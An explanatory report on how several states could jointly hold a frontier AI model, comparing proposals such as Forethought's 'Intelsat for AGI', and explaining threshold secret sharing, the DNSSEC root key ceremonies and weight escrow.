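# Joint custody and equal access for a shared frontier AI model

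## What is joint custody of an AI model meant to prevent?

Under joint custody, several states hold an AI model together, and none of them can open, copy, alter or run it without the consent of others. States would mostly want this for a frontier model, one at or near the most capable level of its time. Such models are expensive enough that states might pool money, chips and engineers to build one, and a state that has paid for a fifth of a model has reason to worry that another state could end up with all of it.

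Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, describe the technical side of the idea as "shared model governance", in which the parties divide control so that nobody can train or run the model unless all of them agree. They mention collaboration between state-backed institutes as one possible use. Most of the concern is about the host state, the member whose territory holds the data centres or the stored model, because its police can enter the building and its courts can give orders to the staff.

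### Weights, training and inference

A modern AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that sets the order in which chips multiply and add them. To train a language model, developers start with more or less random weights and feed in a large body of text. They have the model predict the next word, measure the error, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it, repeating this process a vast number of times. During inference, which comes after training, a user types a question and the chips do the same kind of arithmetic with fixed weights to produce an answer. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) note in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that one training run takes far more computing than one answer. Most AI computing still goes to inference because so many people use the models.

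Finished weights are worth stealing because running a model costs far less than training it. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites a reported training cost of 78 million dollars for GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, and puts the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief who gets the weights avoids the training cost. By RAND's account, the thief then needs only chips to run the model and its architecture (the layout of the network), which is harder to keep secret than the weights and which the thief may be able to infer from them anyway.

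### A file that fits on one drive

Developers commonly store each weight in two bytes, so a model with one trillion weights takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single ordinary drive. For example, *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists a Google model with 31 billion weights at 58.2 gibibytes, or about 62.5 billion bytes, which is slightly more than two bytes per weight.

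Real frontier models are close to the round number. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets* (2026) places it very near the frontier at release. Moonshot uses a compact four-bit format, according to its documentation, *Kimi K3*. At half a byte per weight, the file would be 1.4 terabytes, compared with 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per weight. The chipmaker AMD gives the actual size as about 1.56 terabytes, presumably because some parts of the model stay at higher precision.

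Two terabytes take about 27 minutes to copy over a ten-gigabit network connection. SecurityWeek points out that advanced intruders can copy the weights without altering the file, so the owner may never find out. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) calls the job trivial for someone with unthrottled access. RAND notes that the size of the files gives defenders some help, since terabytes in transit are easier to notice or block. This helps against outsiders, but much less against a host state that runs the network and employs the people who monitor it.

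The file is useless without chips, though. According to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of vLLM, a program for running models, one copy of Kimi K3 barely fits into a machine with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips and needs at least sixteen chips of the B200 generation. Serving the public takes far more. Moonshot had all the weights but was short of chips, and it stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions within days of the launch. Liu and Zhang's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions* (2026) reports that it did so because 48 hours of requests had brought it close to its capacity limit.

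A shortage of chips limits how much a holder can do with a copied model more than whether it can use the model at all. Most states could find eight chips to run a copy, but far fewer have the data centres to use it across an army or an economy. Sastry and colleagues say chips are easier to control than trained models because chips are physical objects that people can count and withhold, while a model is easy to share and one user's copy takes nothing away from another's.

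Joint custody of a model's weights would not stop a member from calling home its engineers who had worked on the project and using what they learned to train its own model, if it had the chips. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares weights, which an organisation can gather on guarded servers, with the techniques used to make them, which are scattered over code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

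### Six powers over one model

"Control of the model" is too coarse a phrase for what the members would have to divide. It covers at least six powers:

- storing the weights, possibly in encrypted form, so that the keeper cannot read what it keeps;
- opening them, that is, turning the encrypted file back into usable numbers;
- running the model to get outputs;
- altering it by further training;
- releasing the weights to outsiders or to everybody;
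- deleting them.

Someone can hold one of these powers without the others. Anyone who uses a commercial chatbot has a little of the power to run a model and none of the other powers. A vault operator might store an encrypted copy of a model for years without being able to run it. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, sketches a multinational project in which deploying a model and releasing its weights are decided by separate votes. That seems right, because a release, unlike a deployment, can't be ended. RAND notes that guarding any particular copy has no further value once the model is public.

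Altering a model deserves more attention than it tends to get, because it can change the model a good deal and usually takes much less computing than the original training. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, it published the new weights on 4 November 2026, a little over three months after the old ones. The new model has the same number of weights but scored 3.5 points higher on *JFinBench* (2026), a set of questions from Japanese financial certification exams.

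The six powers are also unequal. A member that can open the weights and has chips can run, alter and release them without asking anyone. The power to delete is more limited because it reaches only known copies. If the members agreed to destroy the model and one secretly kept a copy, that member would become its only owner.

### Five fears

Imagine a project of five states, in which the largest contributor hosts the data centres.

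The crudest threat to a shared model is open seizure by the host government. If the model turns out better than anyone expected, that government might declare it a matter of national security and send soldiers to take over the site, and the foreign engineers would go home. Forethought worries about this case, in which the United States, as host, "takes full control of the data centres after creating AGI" (artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can). A host might also take control without soldiers, by nationalising the operator by law. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Nick Bostrom's proposal for a developer with shareholders in many countries, includes various legal devices to make expropriation by any government difficult and costly, but the host government could still halt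 the development of more advanced models.

Joint custody is meant to prevent any member from secretly copying the model, which could happen without any visible sign. For example, a technician employed by the host could swap out a drive during routine maintenance and pass it to an intelligence service. The partners would still vote on every use of the official copy, but their votes would matter much less because the host would have its own. The host is the most likely to try this, but any member with staff near the unencrypted file could.

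Joint custody is also meant to prevent cut-off, where one member ends another's access to the model without stealing anything. Suppose that the smallest of the five members has moved its tax office, its hospitals and part of its air defence onto the model. It falls out with the host over tariffs, and the host blocks its requests. Sastry and colleagues say more generally that a country that relies on data centres abroad, or on foreign owners, may face sabotage, price hikes and political interference.

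A member may also fear that another member will secretly use the model more than agreed. For example, the five may agree that each gets a fifth of the computing time, but the host could run the model for another six hours at night on idle machines in the same building, to look for flaws in other countries' software or to speed up its own weapons research. A partner that was watching only for theft would not detect this, because the weights never leave the site.

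The last fear is that somebody trains the model to favour one member. Engineers who answer to one government could secretly add examples late in training so that the model gives that government's negotiators better advice than everybody else's, or leaves a weakness in the code it writes for the others. Forethought's draft treaty would rule this out with constraints to prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person, but partners might find a violation very hard to detect. Nobody can tell which member a model favours just by looking at its trillions of weights, and further training need not change how many there are.

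Guarding against some of these risks makes others worse. If every member had a full, readable copy of the model and its own chips, no one could cut it off, but any member could run the model in secret, retrain it or give it away. If no member can reach the weights without the others, theft is harder, but a member that depends on the model has more partners who can deny it access.

### Why a promise may not be enough

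The five states could sign a treaty against all of this, and it might help a fair amount with some of it. Everyone can see an open seizure or a cut-off, so the partners can respond with sanctions, and a host that expects to need them again has a reason to hold back. Secret copying and secret extra use are harder cases because the partners can't punish a breach they haven't noticed. Discovering a breach late may not help much either, since a court can't make sure that every copy of a file is gone. By RAND's count, a model then among the best in the world has leaked beyond recall at least once, and perhaps twice.

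The potential gain from breaking the agreement also matters, because states tend to keep a promise while they would lose more than they gain by breaking it. If sole possession of a model gave a state a large enough military or economic lead, the gain from one breach could outweigh every penalty in the treaty, and the state might use the model itself to fend off the penalties. Forethought thinks that governments close to AGI would see themselves as facing "total disempowerment" if others got there first, and that one shouldn't expect them to behave as they do today. Governments also change, and even a state that means its promise when it signs may be unable to convince others that it will keep it, which political scientists call a commitment problem.

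### Allies and rivals

Which fear matters most depends on who the members are. In Forethought's proposal, the founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share sensitive intelligence, along with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are included for their role in the chip supply chain. States like these do not plan for war with one another, so they mostly have to fear dependence. They could lose access during a trade dispute, or the host could secretly take more than its share. They also have some leverage outside the project, since a few of them could withhold the machines that make advanced chips.

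Between rivals such as the United States and China, the main risks to prevent are probably that one side copies the model or seizes it. Each would expect the other's intelligence services to try, and each would have to plan for the model being used against it in a conflict. Forethought leaves China out of the founding group because it presumes the United States would not accept China's membership, though its plan encourages China to join later.

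Rivals also have a stronger reason to care about relative gains, the term scholars of international relations use for how much one state gains compared with another. A state may refuse a profitable deal if another state would profit more, because the other state could use the difference to gain power over it. For example, if a shared model would make one country's economy 5 per cent larger and its rival's 10 per cent larger, the first country might prefer to have no shared model.

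Such a project raises several questions. What arrangements have people already proposed? Can the members store the weights so that none of them can take the file alone, and can they train and run a model that no member holds in full? Could special chips hide the weights even from the state that owns the building housing them? What would equal access require, and would usage records expose a member that secretly runs the model? How did earlier attempts to share control of nuclear weapons and nuclear fuel turn out? Would any of these measures reassure a rival, and would the members accept the resulting losses in speed and safety research?

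## What arrangements have been proposed?

The main plans for a shared frontier model come from researchers at universities and think tanks, not governments, and none has been carried out. The plans differ mostly in how much the strongest member may decide alone and in what it would physically hold if it stopped cooperating.

### Intelsat for AGI

The most detailed plan, which Forethought published in January 2026, would have nine founding members. Its author, the philosopher William MacAskill, calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites. He tentatively thinks that such a project is feasible and desirable, but he is sure that many of the specifics are wrong and doesn't currently plan to take this research further.

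The project would raise money by selling equity, and countries would vote in proportion to their equity. The United States would get 52 per cent. The other eight founders would share 15 per cent, an average of less than 2 per cent each. Another 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that have verifiably not tried to train very large models without permission and have not attacked a member. The project would sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries could vote.

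Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, which the United States has on its own. Major decisions, which need two thirds of the votes, include which company builds the AI, what limits apply to the rules it follows, when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, and whether to amend the treaty. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) justifies this split on the grounds that allies can get most of the benefit of a joint project from influence over a few decisions, and that the plan becomes more feasible and less bureaucratic if the United States runs everything else. The United States would also share the cost with its allies and secure its supply of scarce chips.

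A company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would develop the model under contract. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for them. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that decrypting them would require the consent of six of the nine founders. MacAskill intends the kill switches and the encryption to guard against seizure by the United States.

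The draft treaty that he appends to the plan specifies where the data centres go and makes the organisation the owner of the models. It does not mention kill switches or dividing the weights, perhaps only because it is a short sketch in plain English. A state that signed it as it stands would get votes but no physical safeguard.

The draft also limits access to the models. Countries in good standing may buy access through an API, which lets their software send requests to a model running on someone else's machines. Members get this too, along with profits, votes and the right to buy frontier chips. But even members have no right to use a model that the project chooses not to make available. Deployment is one of the major decisions, so members' access depends heavily on whether the United States could pass those decisions alone.

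### Testing the voting rule

In Forethought's summary of the plan, major decisions need the agreement of two thirds of the founding members as well as two thirds of the votes. The United States would therefore need the support of five of the other eight founders, however much equity it held. The draft treaty requires only two thirds of the vote share.

Without the founders' condition, the outcome depends on whether non-voting shares count toward the total. If they do, the United States has 52 per cent and needs another 14.7 points. The other eight founders have 15 points between them, so all nine together would just clear the threshold. If one of the larger founders refused, the United States would need votes from later members.

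Now suppose that companies buy the whole 23 per cent and that these shares drop out of the count. Only 77 points remain, and the United States holds 52 of them:

52 / 77 = 67.5 per cent

That share is slightly more than two thirds, so the United States could pass every major decision alone, including amendments to the treaty that protects the other countries. Forethought did not make this calculation, and the plan does not settle how to count the votes, so the result reflects a gap in the text rather than an intention. The American share falls to exactly two thirds when 22 of the 23 points carry no vote, so other countries could remove this power by buying slightly more than one point.

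The same problem could arise even if no company bought shares. The project sells the 23 per cent in stages, so none of it has an owner at the start. If unsold shares don't count, the United States begins with 67.5 per cent of the votes. It is also unclear whether the 10 per cent for countries in good standing carries votes, since the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership and some of those countries will not be members. If that 10 per cent carried no votes either, the American share would be 52/67, or 77.6 per cent.

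Moving the founders' condition from the summary into the treaty would close the gap. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes a different solution, used by the original Intelsat. In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements to own and manage a satellite system together. Votes were based on each country's expected use, which gave the United States 60.1 per cent at first and never less than 50.5 per cent under these agreements. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent, though for some of them the extra amount fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days of deadlock. In practice the members took most decisions unanimously. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965, and the system reached every continent in 1969. Definitive agreements, which took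 effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 per cent and moved management away from COMSAT, the American company that had run the system. Intelsat later lost business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and its members privatised it in 2001.

Intelsat required important decisions to win a fixed amount more of the vote than the United States held, so the United States could not have passed one alone, however the shares shifted. A two-thirds rule would let any member whose share reached two thirds do so.

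MacAskill also borrows the idea of an interim agreement from Intelsat. His treaty would give way to definitive arrangements within five years of AGI, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. The parallel seems weakest here. In 1973 the United States gave up votes over a telephone and television network, as it had expected to when it signed the interim terms. Five years after AGI, it would have to give up votes over a technology that might by then determine which countries have any power. A satellite is also much harder to copy than a model file, so Intelsat's members never had to worry that their host was hiding a second one.

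### An American project with allied partners

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a partnership between the United States, its allies and Western AI companies in which the allies would have no formal votes. He thinks that voting by consensus, by one vote per state or by votes weighted by contribution would risk either gridlock or the United States being outvoted. He considers it more likely that the US Government would make the decisions and would notify and consult its partners. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs and have limited access while the United States has priority.

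The computing clusters would be in the United States, and its national security agencies would guard them. Belfield considers spreading them over several countries, as Forethought would, but expects this to cost more, be less efficient and make the information harder to protect.

The partnership could give members access in two ways. It could run the model centrally and take requests from users in all member states, or it could send the weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each country, which would adapt the model and offer it locally. Belfield compares the second option to a central enrichment plant that ships low-enriched uranium to power stations. Someone would have to monitor the licensees in case they copied the model or trained it to do something dangerous, and he suggests that an international AI agency do this.

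In this plan, the partners' ability to leave restrains the United States. They have things it needs, including Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese chip factories, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity. They might start a rival project without the United States, though Belfield calls this very much a second-best option, since the East Asian allies rely on American protection against China. The partners would also decide separately whether to fund each new cluster and training run, roughly every one to two years, so a host that cheated on one model could lose its partners before the next.

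This check fails if the host believes it has just built the decisive model, because the weights stay in the United States when the partners withdraw.

The same paper describes multiparty control, which could have given the allies more control. Chips would begin a large training run only after several parties had approved it cryptographically, which Belfield likens to handing out vetoes. However, he proposes this as a way to make smuggled chips useless and does not include it in the partnership.

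### A partnership of middle powers

Excluding the United States is a simpler way to stop it from dominating a project. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries that have serious AI talent and computing resources but are too small to stay at the frontier alone. Neither the United States nor China would be a partner. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the blueprint in November 2025, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is one of its many authors.

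The blueprint proposes that countries pool their resources, because a country that depends on American or Chinese models risks being cut off, while one that avoids them falls behind. By its figures for October 2025, the G7 countries without the United States had computing power equivalent to about 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000. It projects that by 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the cluster for it $20.6 billion. That is too much for any one of these countries to sustain, but perhaps not for all of them together.

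The blueprint leaves most questions about control open. It suggests a few core facilities, fewer than there are member states, and a leadership that can act quickly under the members' oversight, but it sets no voting rule. The founders would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally, release them openly or combine these approaches. Abecassis and colleagues assume licensing only as an illustration. In one note, they propose that access could grow with a member's contributions of money, computing, data or talent.

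Without a superpower in the group, no member would start with anything like a 52 per cent share. The blueprint also argues that members with different interests would find it hard to agree to withhold the technology. But with few core facilities, only some members would host one, and a French or German host could copy a file as easily as an American one. The blueprint has no safeguard against this. The partners would also still depend on Washington, because in practice they would be running American chips.

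### Two earlier models

The idea of a single international project is a few years older. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed the strictest version, a single facility with a ban on advanced AI development everywhere else. *Taking control* (2023), published the same month, urged governments to set it up. The suggested limit outside the facility was 10²⁴ arithmetic operations per training run. By Belfield's figures, training GPT-4 had already taken about twenty times that many. Forethought's draft treaty would set the limit a thousand times higher than 10²⁴.

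MAGIC's main protection against a dominant host would be its location on neutral ground, for example in Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. Isolated computers, background checks and compartmentalised research teams would guard the models. Signatories would share the benefits, beginning with things like medical discoveries, but not necessarily the research, since Hausenloy and colleagues want many countries to join the ban but few to take part in the most advanced research. A small signatory would therefore give up any frontier model of its own in exchange for a share of the benefits, and the proposal has no voting rule that would let the signatory defend that share. Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately set aside whether the ban is politically feasible.

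"CERN for AI" takes its name from the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and people have used it to mean different things. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a European institution costing 30 to 35 billion euros over its first three years. The founders would be countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, along with partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada. Their political representatives would sit on a board where votes depend partly on investment, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. Strategic decisions such as expansion might also need a supermajority of the founders, much as in Forethought's summary.

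Access would tighten as the models became more dangerous. The institution would at first publish its models' weights for anyone to use. It would license the weights of riskier models to qualified firms, but keep the weights of the most dangerous models and only answer users' requests. Full members would have votes and access to the sensitive models, while partial members would have neither.

Petropoulos and colleagues also want the project to be able to discipline members by suspending their votes, restricting their access to sensitive technology or, in the worst case, expelling them. Most organisations need some power like this, but when members run hospitals and tax offices on the shared model, it also provides a lawful way to cut a member off. Members would want to know how large a majority that would require.

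The EU has since announced a smaller initiative, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. The Centre for Future Generations, which published the CERN blueprint, thinks this initiative, if the EU designs it properly, could become the research hub of such an institution.

### Shares instead of seats

Nick Bostrom doubts that a new treaty organisation could be set up in time. His *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* would leave development to ordinary companies, probably American ones, and let people and governments all over the world fund them by buying shares. Existing property law would cover much of what other proposals leave to a treaty. Bostrom hopes that wealthy and influential Americans who own shares would resist a seizure. Mining firms sometimes take on prominent local families as co-investors for the same reason.

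This model also separates ownership from voting power. In Bostrom's illustration, one class of share carries one vote, a second carries ten and a third carries a thousand. Anyone might buy the first class, while the company could reserve the third for founders and other key parties. He also mentions a possible limit of 20 per cent for investors from any single foreign country, which would not apply to the host country.

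The company would hold the weights and choose its customers, subject to the host country's laws. To discourage a takeover, it could keep some of its data centres and intellectual property, including copies of the weights, abroad. This would protect the data centres better than the weights, since the host country could still seize a copy of the weights held on its territory.

Bostrom describes a kill switch more precisely than Forethought does. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages to the American data centres, which would keep running only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, for instance, any six could stop the machines by withholding their messages, but five could not. Forethought would give all the founders access to its switches but doesn't say whether one founder could use a switch alone.

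Shares protect an investor's money better than they protect a country's access to the models. The United States could ban exports of the best models on security grounds while leaving foreign shareholders' dividends untouched. Bostrom expects that a host country might restrict sales in this way and that rivals such as China may therefore continue their own projects. He argues only that they would have stronger reasons to continue if the alternative were a purely American project.

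### Who would hold what

| Proposal | Who holds the weights | Who gets access | What restrains the strongest member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | The nine founders, each with an encrypted part | Members and countries in good standing, for models that the project opens up | A two-thirds vote, kill switches and divided weights |
| Belfield | Sites in the United States, perhaps also licensed bodies in member states | Users in member states, centrally or through the licensed bodies | The partners' freedom to leave |
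| Abecassis and colleagues | For the founders to decide | Members, perhaps in proportion to what they contribute | The absence of a superpower |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | One guarded facility | Signatories share benefits but not necessarily research | A neutral site |
| Petropoulos and colleagues | The institution, and licensees or the public for safer models | Depends on the model's risk and the level of membership | A weighted supermajority |
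| *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* | The company, with some assets abroad | Customers, within the host's laws | Property rights, foreign assets and shared kill switches |

Most of the restraints in the last column depend on a government still wanting something from its partners. A state that has decided to break with them can ignore a vote, and it can accept their departure if it already has the model. Kill switches are meant for that situation, but they stop the machines without removing the model's weights. Only Forethought's divided weights are meant to leave such a state without a usable copy, and MacAskill proposes them only "if technically feasible".

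## Can stored weights be locked and held in escrow so that no member can take them alone?

The lock that Forethought wants is feasible for stored weights, and the mathematics behind it dates from 1979. The members would encrypt the weights file, making it unreadable without the key, and then split the key so that only a large enough group of them could reconstruct it.

A typical key is a number 256 binary digits long, whatever the size of the file. It has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far too many to try. Every founder could therefore keep a full encrypted copy, so nobody could destroy the model by wiping one site. A member that wanted to take the model would still need the key.

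### Dividing a key

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, this takes 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. For six members out of nine, it would take 126 locks and 56 keys each. Shamir's solution, now called threshold secret sharing, hides the secret in a curve instead of behind locks.

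Suppose that Canada, Japan and Germany want to share the secret number 5 so that any two of them can restore it. Two points fix a straight line, and one point doesn't. So they (or a machine they trust) pick a random slope, say 3, and draw the line 5 + 3x. The secret is the height of the line at x = 0. Each country gets the height at a different point:

- Canada, at x = 1, gets 8;
- Japan, at x = 2, gets 11;
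- Germany, at x = 3, gets 14.

If Canada and Japan compare shares, they find that the line rises by 3 per step. Going back one step from Canada's 8 gives 5. Canada and Germany find a rise of 6 over two steps, which is also 3 per step, so they get 5 too.

Canada alone should learn nothing from its 8, but ordinary arithmetic doesn't quite guarantee this. If Canada knew that the slope was a positive whole number, for instance, it could rule out every secret above 7. Shamir therefore works modulo a prime number, here 17, which means that the numbers run from 0 to 16 and then start again at 0, like hours on a clock. Canada can now make any secret fit its share:

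| Possible secret | Slope that fits | Canada's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 + 8 = 8 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 + 3 = 8 |
| 12 | 13 | 12 + 13 = 25, which is 8 modulo 17 |
| 16 | 9 | 16 + 9 = 25, which is 8 modulo 17 |

The same is true of the other thirteen values. Each of the 17 possible secrets goes with exactly one slope, and all the slopes were equally likely, so Canada knows no more about the secret than it did before it got its share, and a faster computer wouldn't help.

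A higher threshold needs a curve with more bends. For a threshold of six, the curve is a polynomial of degree five, which any six points determine. Someone who has only five points learns nothing about the secret, because every possible value remains equally likely. The prime has to be larger than the key, but each share is only about as long as the key and fits on a smartcard.

The scheme has some practical weaknesses. Whoever draws the curve knows the secret, and any machine that recombines the shares holds a copy of it. Shamir imagines a device that builds a temporary copy of a company's signing key and then destroys it, and the members of an AI project would have to trust their device to do the same. A member can also cheat by handing over a false share. If Japan gives 12 instead of 11, Canada calculates a slope of 4 and a wrong secret of 4, while Japan, which has seen Canada's 8 and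 knows its own real share, gets the correct secret of 5. Cryptographers have since found ways to check shares for this kind of fraud and to generate a key jointly, so that no single party ever knows it.

None of this protects against copies made before the weights were encrypted. Training produces unencrypted weights, and a host that kept a copy of them does not need the key.

### Six of nine founders

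With Forethought's threshold of six founders out of nine, the United States would need five partners to open the file, and any four founders could block the opening by refusing. The project could lose three shares and still recover the key, while a thief with five shares could not recover any of it.

The threshold happens to suit the founders that Forethought lists. The five English-speaking countries together would be one share short of it, and the four countries from the chip supply chain would be just enough to block the others from reaching it.

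However, the lock distributes power differently from the votes. Nine founders can form 84 groups of six, and any of the 28 groups that leave out the United States could open the weights over its objections. The voting rule would prevent this, because a decision needs two thirds of the votes and the United States holds 52 per cent. A government that insisted on 52 per cent of the votes would probably not accept one ninth of the key.

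Shamir's scheme allows unequal shares. In his example, a company's president holds three shares, each vice-president two and each other executive one, and it takes three shares to sign a cheque. To give the United States a veto, the founders could issue it four shares and each other country one, and set the threshold at nine of the twelve. The other eight countries would hold only eight shares, so they could not reach the threshold without the United States. The United States would still need five of them, and any four could still block it. Of the possible groups of six, only the 56 that include the United States could reach the threshold.

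The founders could also make the United States a mandatory keyholder. They would split the key into two random-looking numbers that add up to it, give one to the United States, and divide the other among the remaining eight so that any five of them could recover that number. This gives the same result but is more flexible, because the mandatory keyholder need not be a founder. It could be a neutral agency whose part is needed along with those of any six founders. A government could also split its own part, for example between its executive and its legislature, so that a new leader could not use it alone.

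A keyholder whose key is required can lock everyone else out, on purpose or by accident. The International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members are experts in cryptography, required keys from all three trustees to count the votes in its 2025 election. Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, reports that one trustee lost his key and the association had to void the election. It decided to require only two of the three keys in the new election. That protects against one lost key, but it also lets any two trustees read the votes together, which the old rule was meant to prevent.

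A key also can't restrict how the weights are used once they are decrypted. The founders might vote to open the weights only for a safety test, but combining six shares produces a readable file that could also be released publicly.

### The internet's root key

A divided key has for years protected the internet's domain name system, which translates names like example.org into network addresses. A chain of digital signatures lets computers check that nobody has altered the system's answers. The chain starts from a single key for the root, the top level of the system. ICANN, an American non-profit, coordinates the system, and its affiliate Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) keeps the root key in tamper-resistant boxes at two guarded sites, one on each side of the United States.

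PTI needs three of seven "crypto officers" to switch on one of the boxes, and they have to stay in the room while it is active. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires the officers to come from separate organisations with no ties to PTI, ICANN or Verisign, the company that signs the root's daily data. Another seven outsiders hold shares of the key that encrypts the backups. Restoring that key takes five of them, and all seven have to prove every year that they still have their shares. If PTI loses track of a backup while moving a new key between sites, even briefly, it has to treat the new key as compromised and never use it. The policy is public and sets the PIN on all the officers' smartcards to 11223344, so the protection comes from who holds the cards.

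The officers can't reach the boxes alone. An administrator and a witness must open the safe room together, and two more people must open the safes. With the three officers, that makes at least seven people in four roles, and nobody may hold more than one. PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) puts the chance of finding a group willing to collude at less than one in a million if 5 per cent of the trusted people are dishonest.

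This figure holds only if people turn dishonest independently. On the same assumption, the chance that at least six of nine founders would be willing to break the agreement is also about one in a million. But governments often act in blocs. If the five English-speaking founders always moved together, with a 5 per cent chance of breaking the agreement as a group, they would need only one of the other four, and the chance of reaching six would rise to 0.9 per cent, about 8,000 times as high. Similarly, a host government can give orders to every administrator, witness and guard in a building at once.

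The procedure seems to work routinely. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists about four ceremonies a year, each usually held to sign the working keys for the next three months. ICANN also replaced the root key itself on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry, relays ICANN's announcement that the change went to plan, although ICANN was still assessing reports of some affected systems. ICANN is due to revoke the old key in January 2027.

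A model would be harder to protect in this way. The root key leaves its safe for a few hours each quarter and is used inside the box. If someone stole it, PTI could issue another, but replacing a stolen model would not stop the thief from using it. The root arrangement also relies on one operator in one country, with outsiders holding some of the smartcards. In 2008 the US Government had considered an option closer to joint custody, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, in which several organisations would each have run part of the operation and held a share of the key.

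### Two people at one company

AI companies use a simpler safeguard, which requires one employee to get another's approval before accessing the weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a system in which an employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. The appendices of the company's February 2026 risk report also discuss weight security.

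Anthropic has also begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the file is so large, a low limit makes copying it slow, which gives a security team more time to notice. At 10 megabits per second, for example, two terabytes would take over 18 days to copy. The limit would not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive.

Anthropic explicitly excludes state attackers, sophisticated insiders and insiders whom a state has compromised from the threats this level of security has to withstand. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a forum post, quotes the company's definition of a "sophisticated" insider, which includes anyone who can request temporary access to systems that process the weights. So Anthropic does not claim that the two-person procedure would stop the people who would use it. The post also argues that a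 company's weights are no safer than the cloud provider that stores them.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) adds that companies make such commitments voluntarily and that their approaches are inconsistent. A joint project could write stricter rules into its treaty. But two employees of one firm answer to the same managers and courts, so for joint custody the people who make and approve a request would have to answer to different governments. Even then, the rule would depend on software that an administrator might be able to override, whereas a divided key leaves nothing to override.

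### When a member leaves

A country that leaves the project takes its share of the secret with it, and nobody can prove that it has deleted every copy. The remaining members can make the old share useless by replacing their own shares with points on a new curve that encodes the same secret.

They don't have to restore the secret to do this. Suppose Germany leaves the three-country example. Canada and Japan draw a random line through zero, such as 6x, and each adds the line's height at its own point to its old share. Modulo 17, Canada's share changes from 8 to 14 and Japan's from 11 to 6. The new shares lie on the line 5 + 9x, which still gives the secret 5. If Germany combines its old share with Canada's new one, it gets 14 instead of 5.

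But if Canada secretly keeps its old share, 8, Canada and Germany can still restore the secret from their two old shares. Refreshing therefore works only if enough of the remaining members delete their old shares. Shamir recommends refreshing often, so that a thief who steals shares one at a time can't combine them. The root key's custodians have done something similar. According to IANA, the ceremony of 25 April 2024 replaced two of the seven backup shareholders and reissued the cards.

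If several members left together, the rest would want to encrypt the weights again with a new key and issue new shares. But those who left might still have the old encrypted file, and six old shares would still open it. Departures also make it easier to block access. With eight founders left and a threshold of six, three could block it instead of four.

Someone who keeps an encrypted copy of the weights might also be able to break the encryption later. Quantum computers mainly threaten the methods used to exchange keys over a network, and are much less of a threat to a file encrypted with a 256-bit key, so it would be safer to deliver key shares by hand. The industry is preparing for quantum attacks. Anthropic's *Security* page lists a joint statement of 2 December 2026 on the move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand them.

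### Depositing a copy

A divided key makes it harder to take the model, but it doesn't help a member that the others have cut off. Escrow is meant for that case. The project would deposit a copy of the model with a third party, which would release it under agreed conditions. Businesses have long done this with software. For example, a bank that depends on a supplier's program may have the supplier deposit the source code with an agent, who gives the bank the code if the supplier goes bankrupt. Forethought's plan has no escrow, so its members would have to design one.

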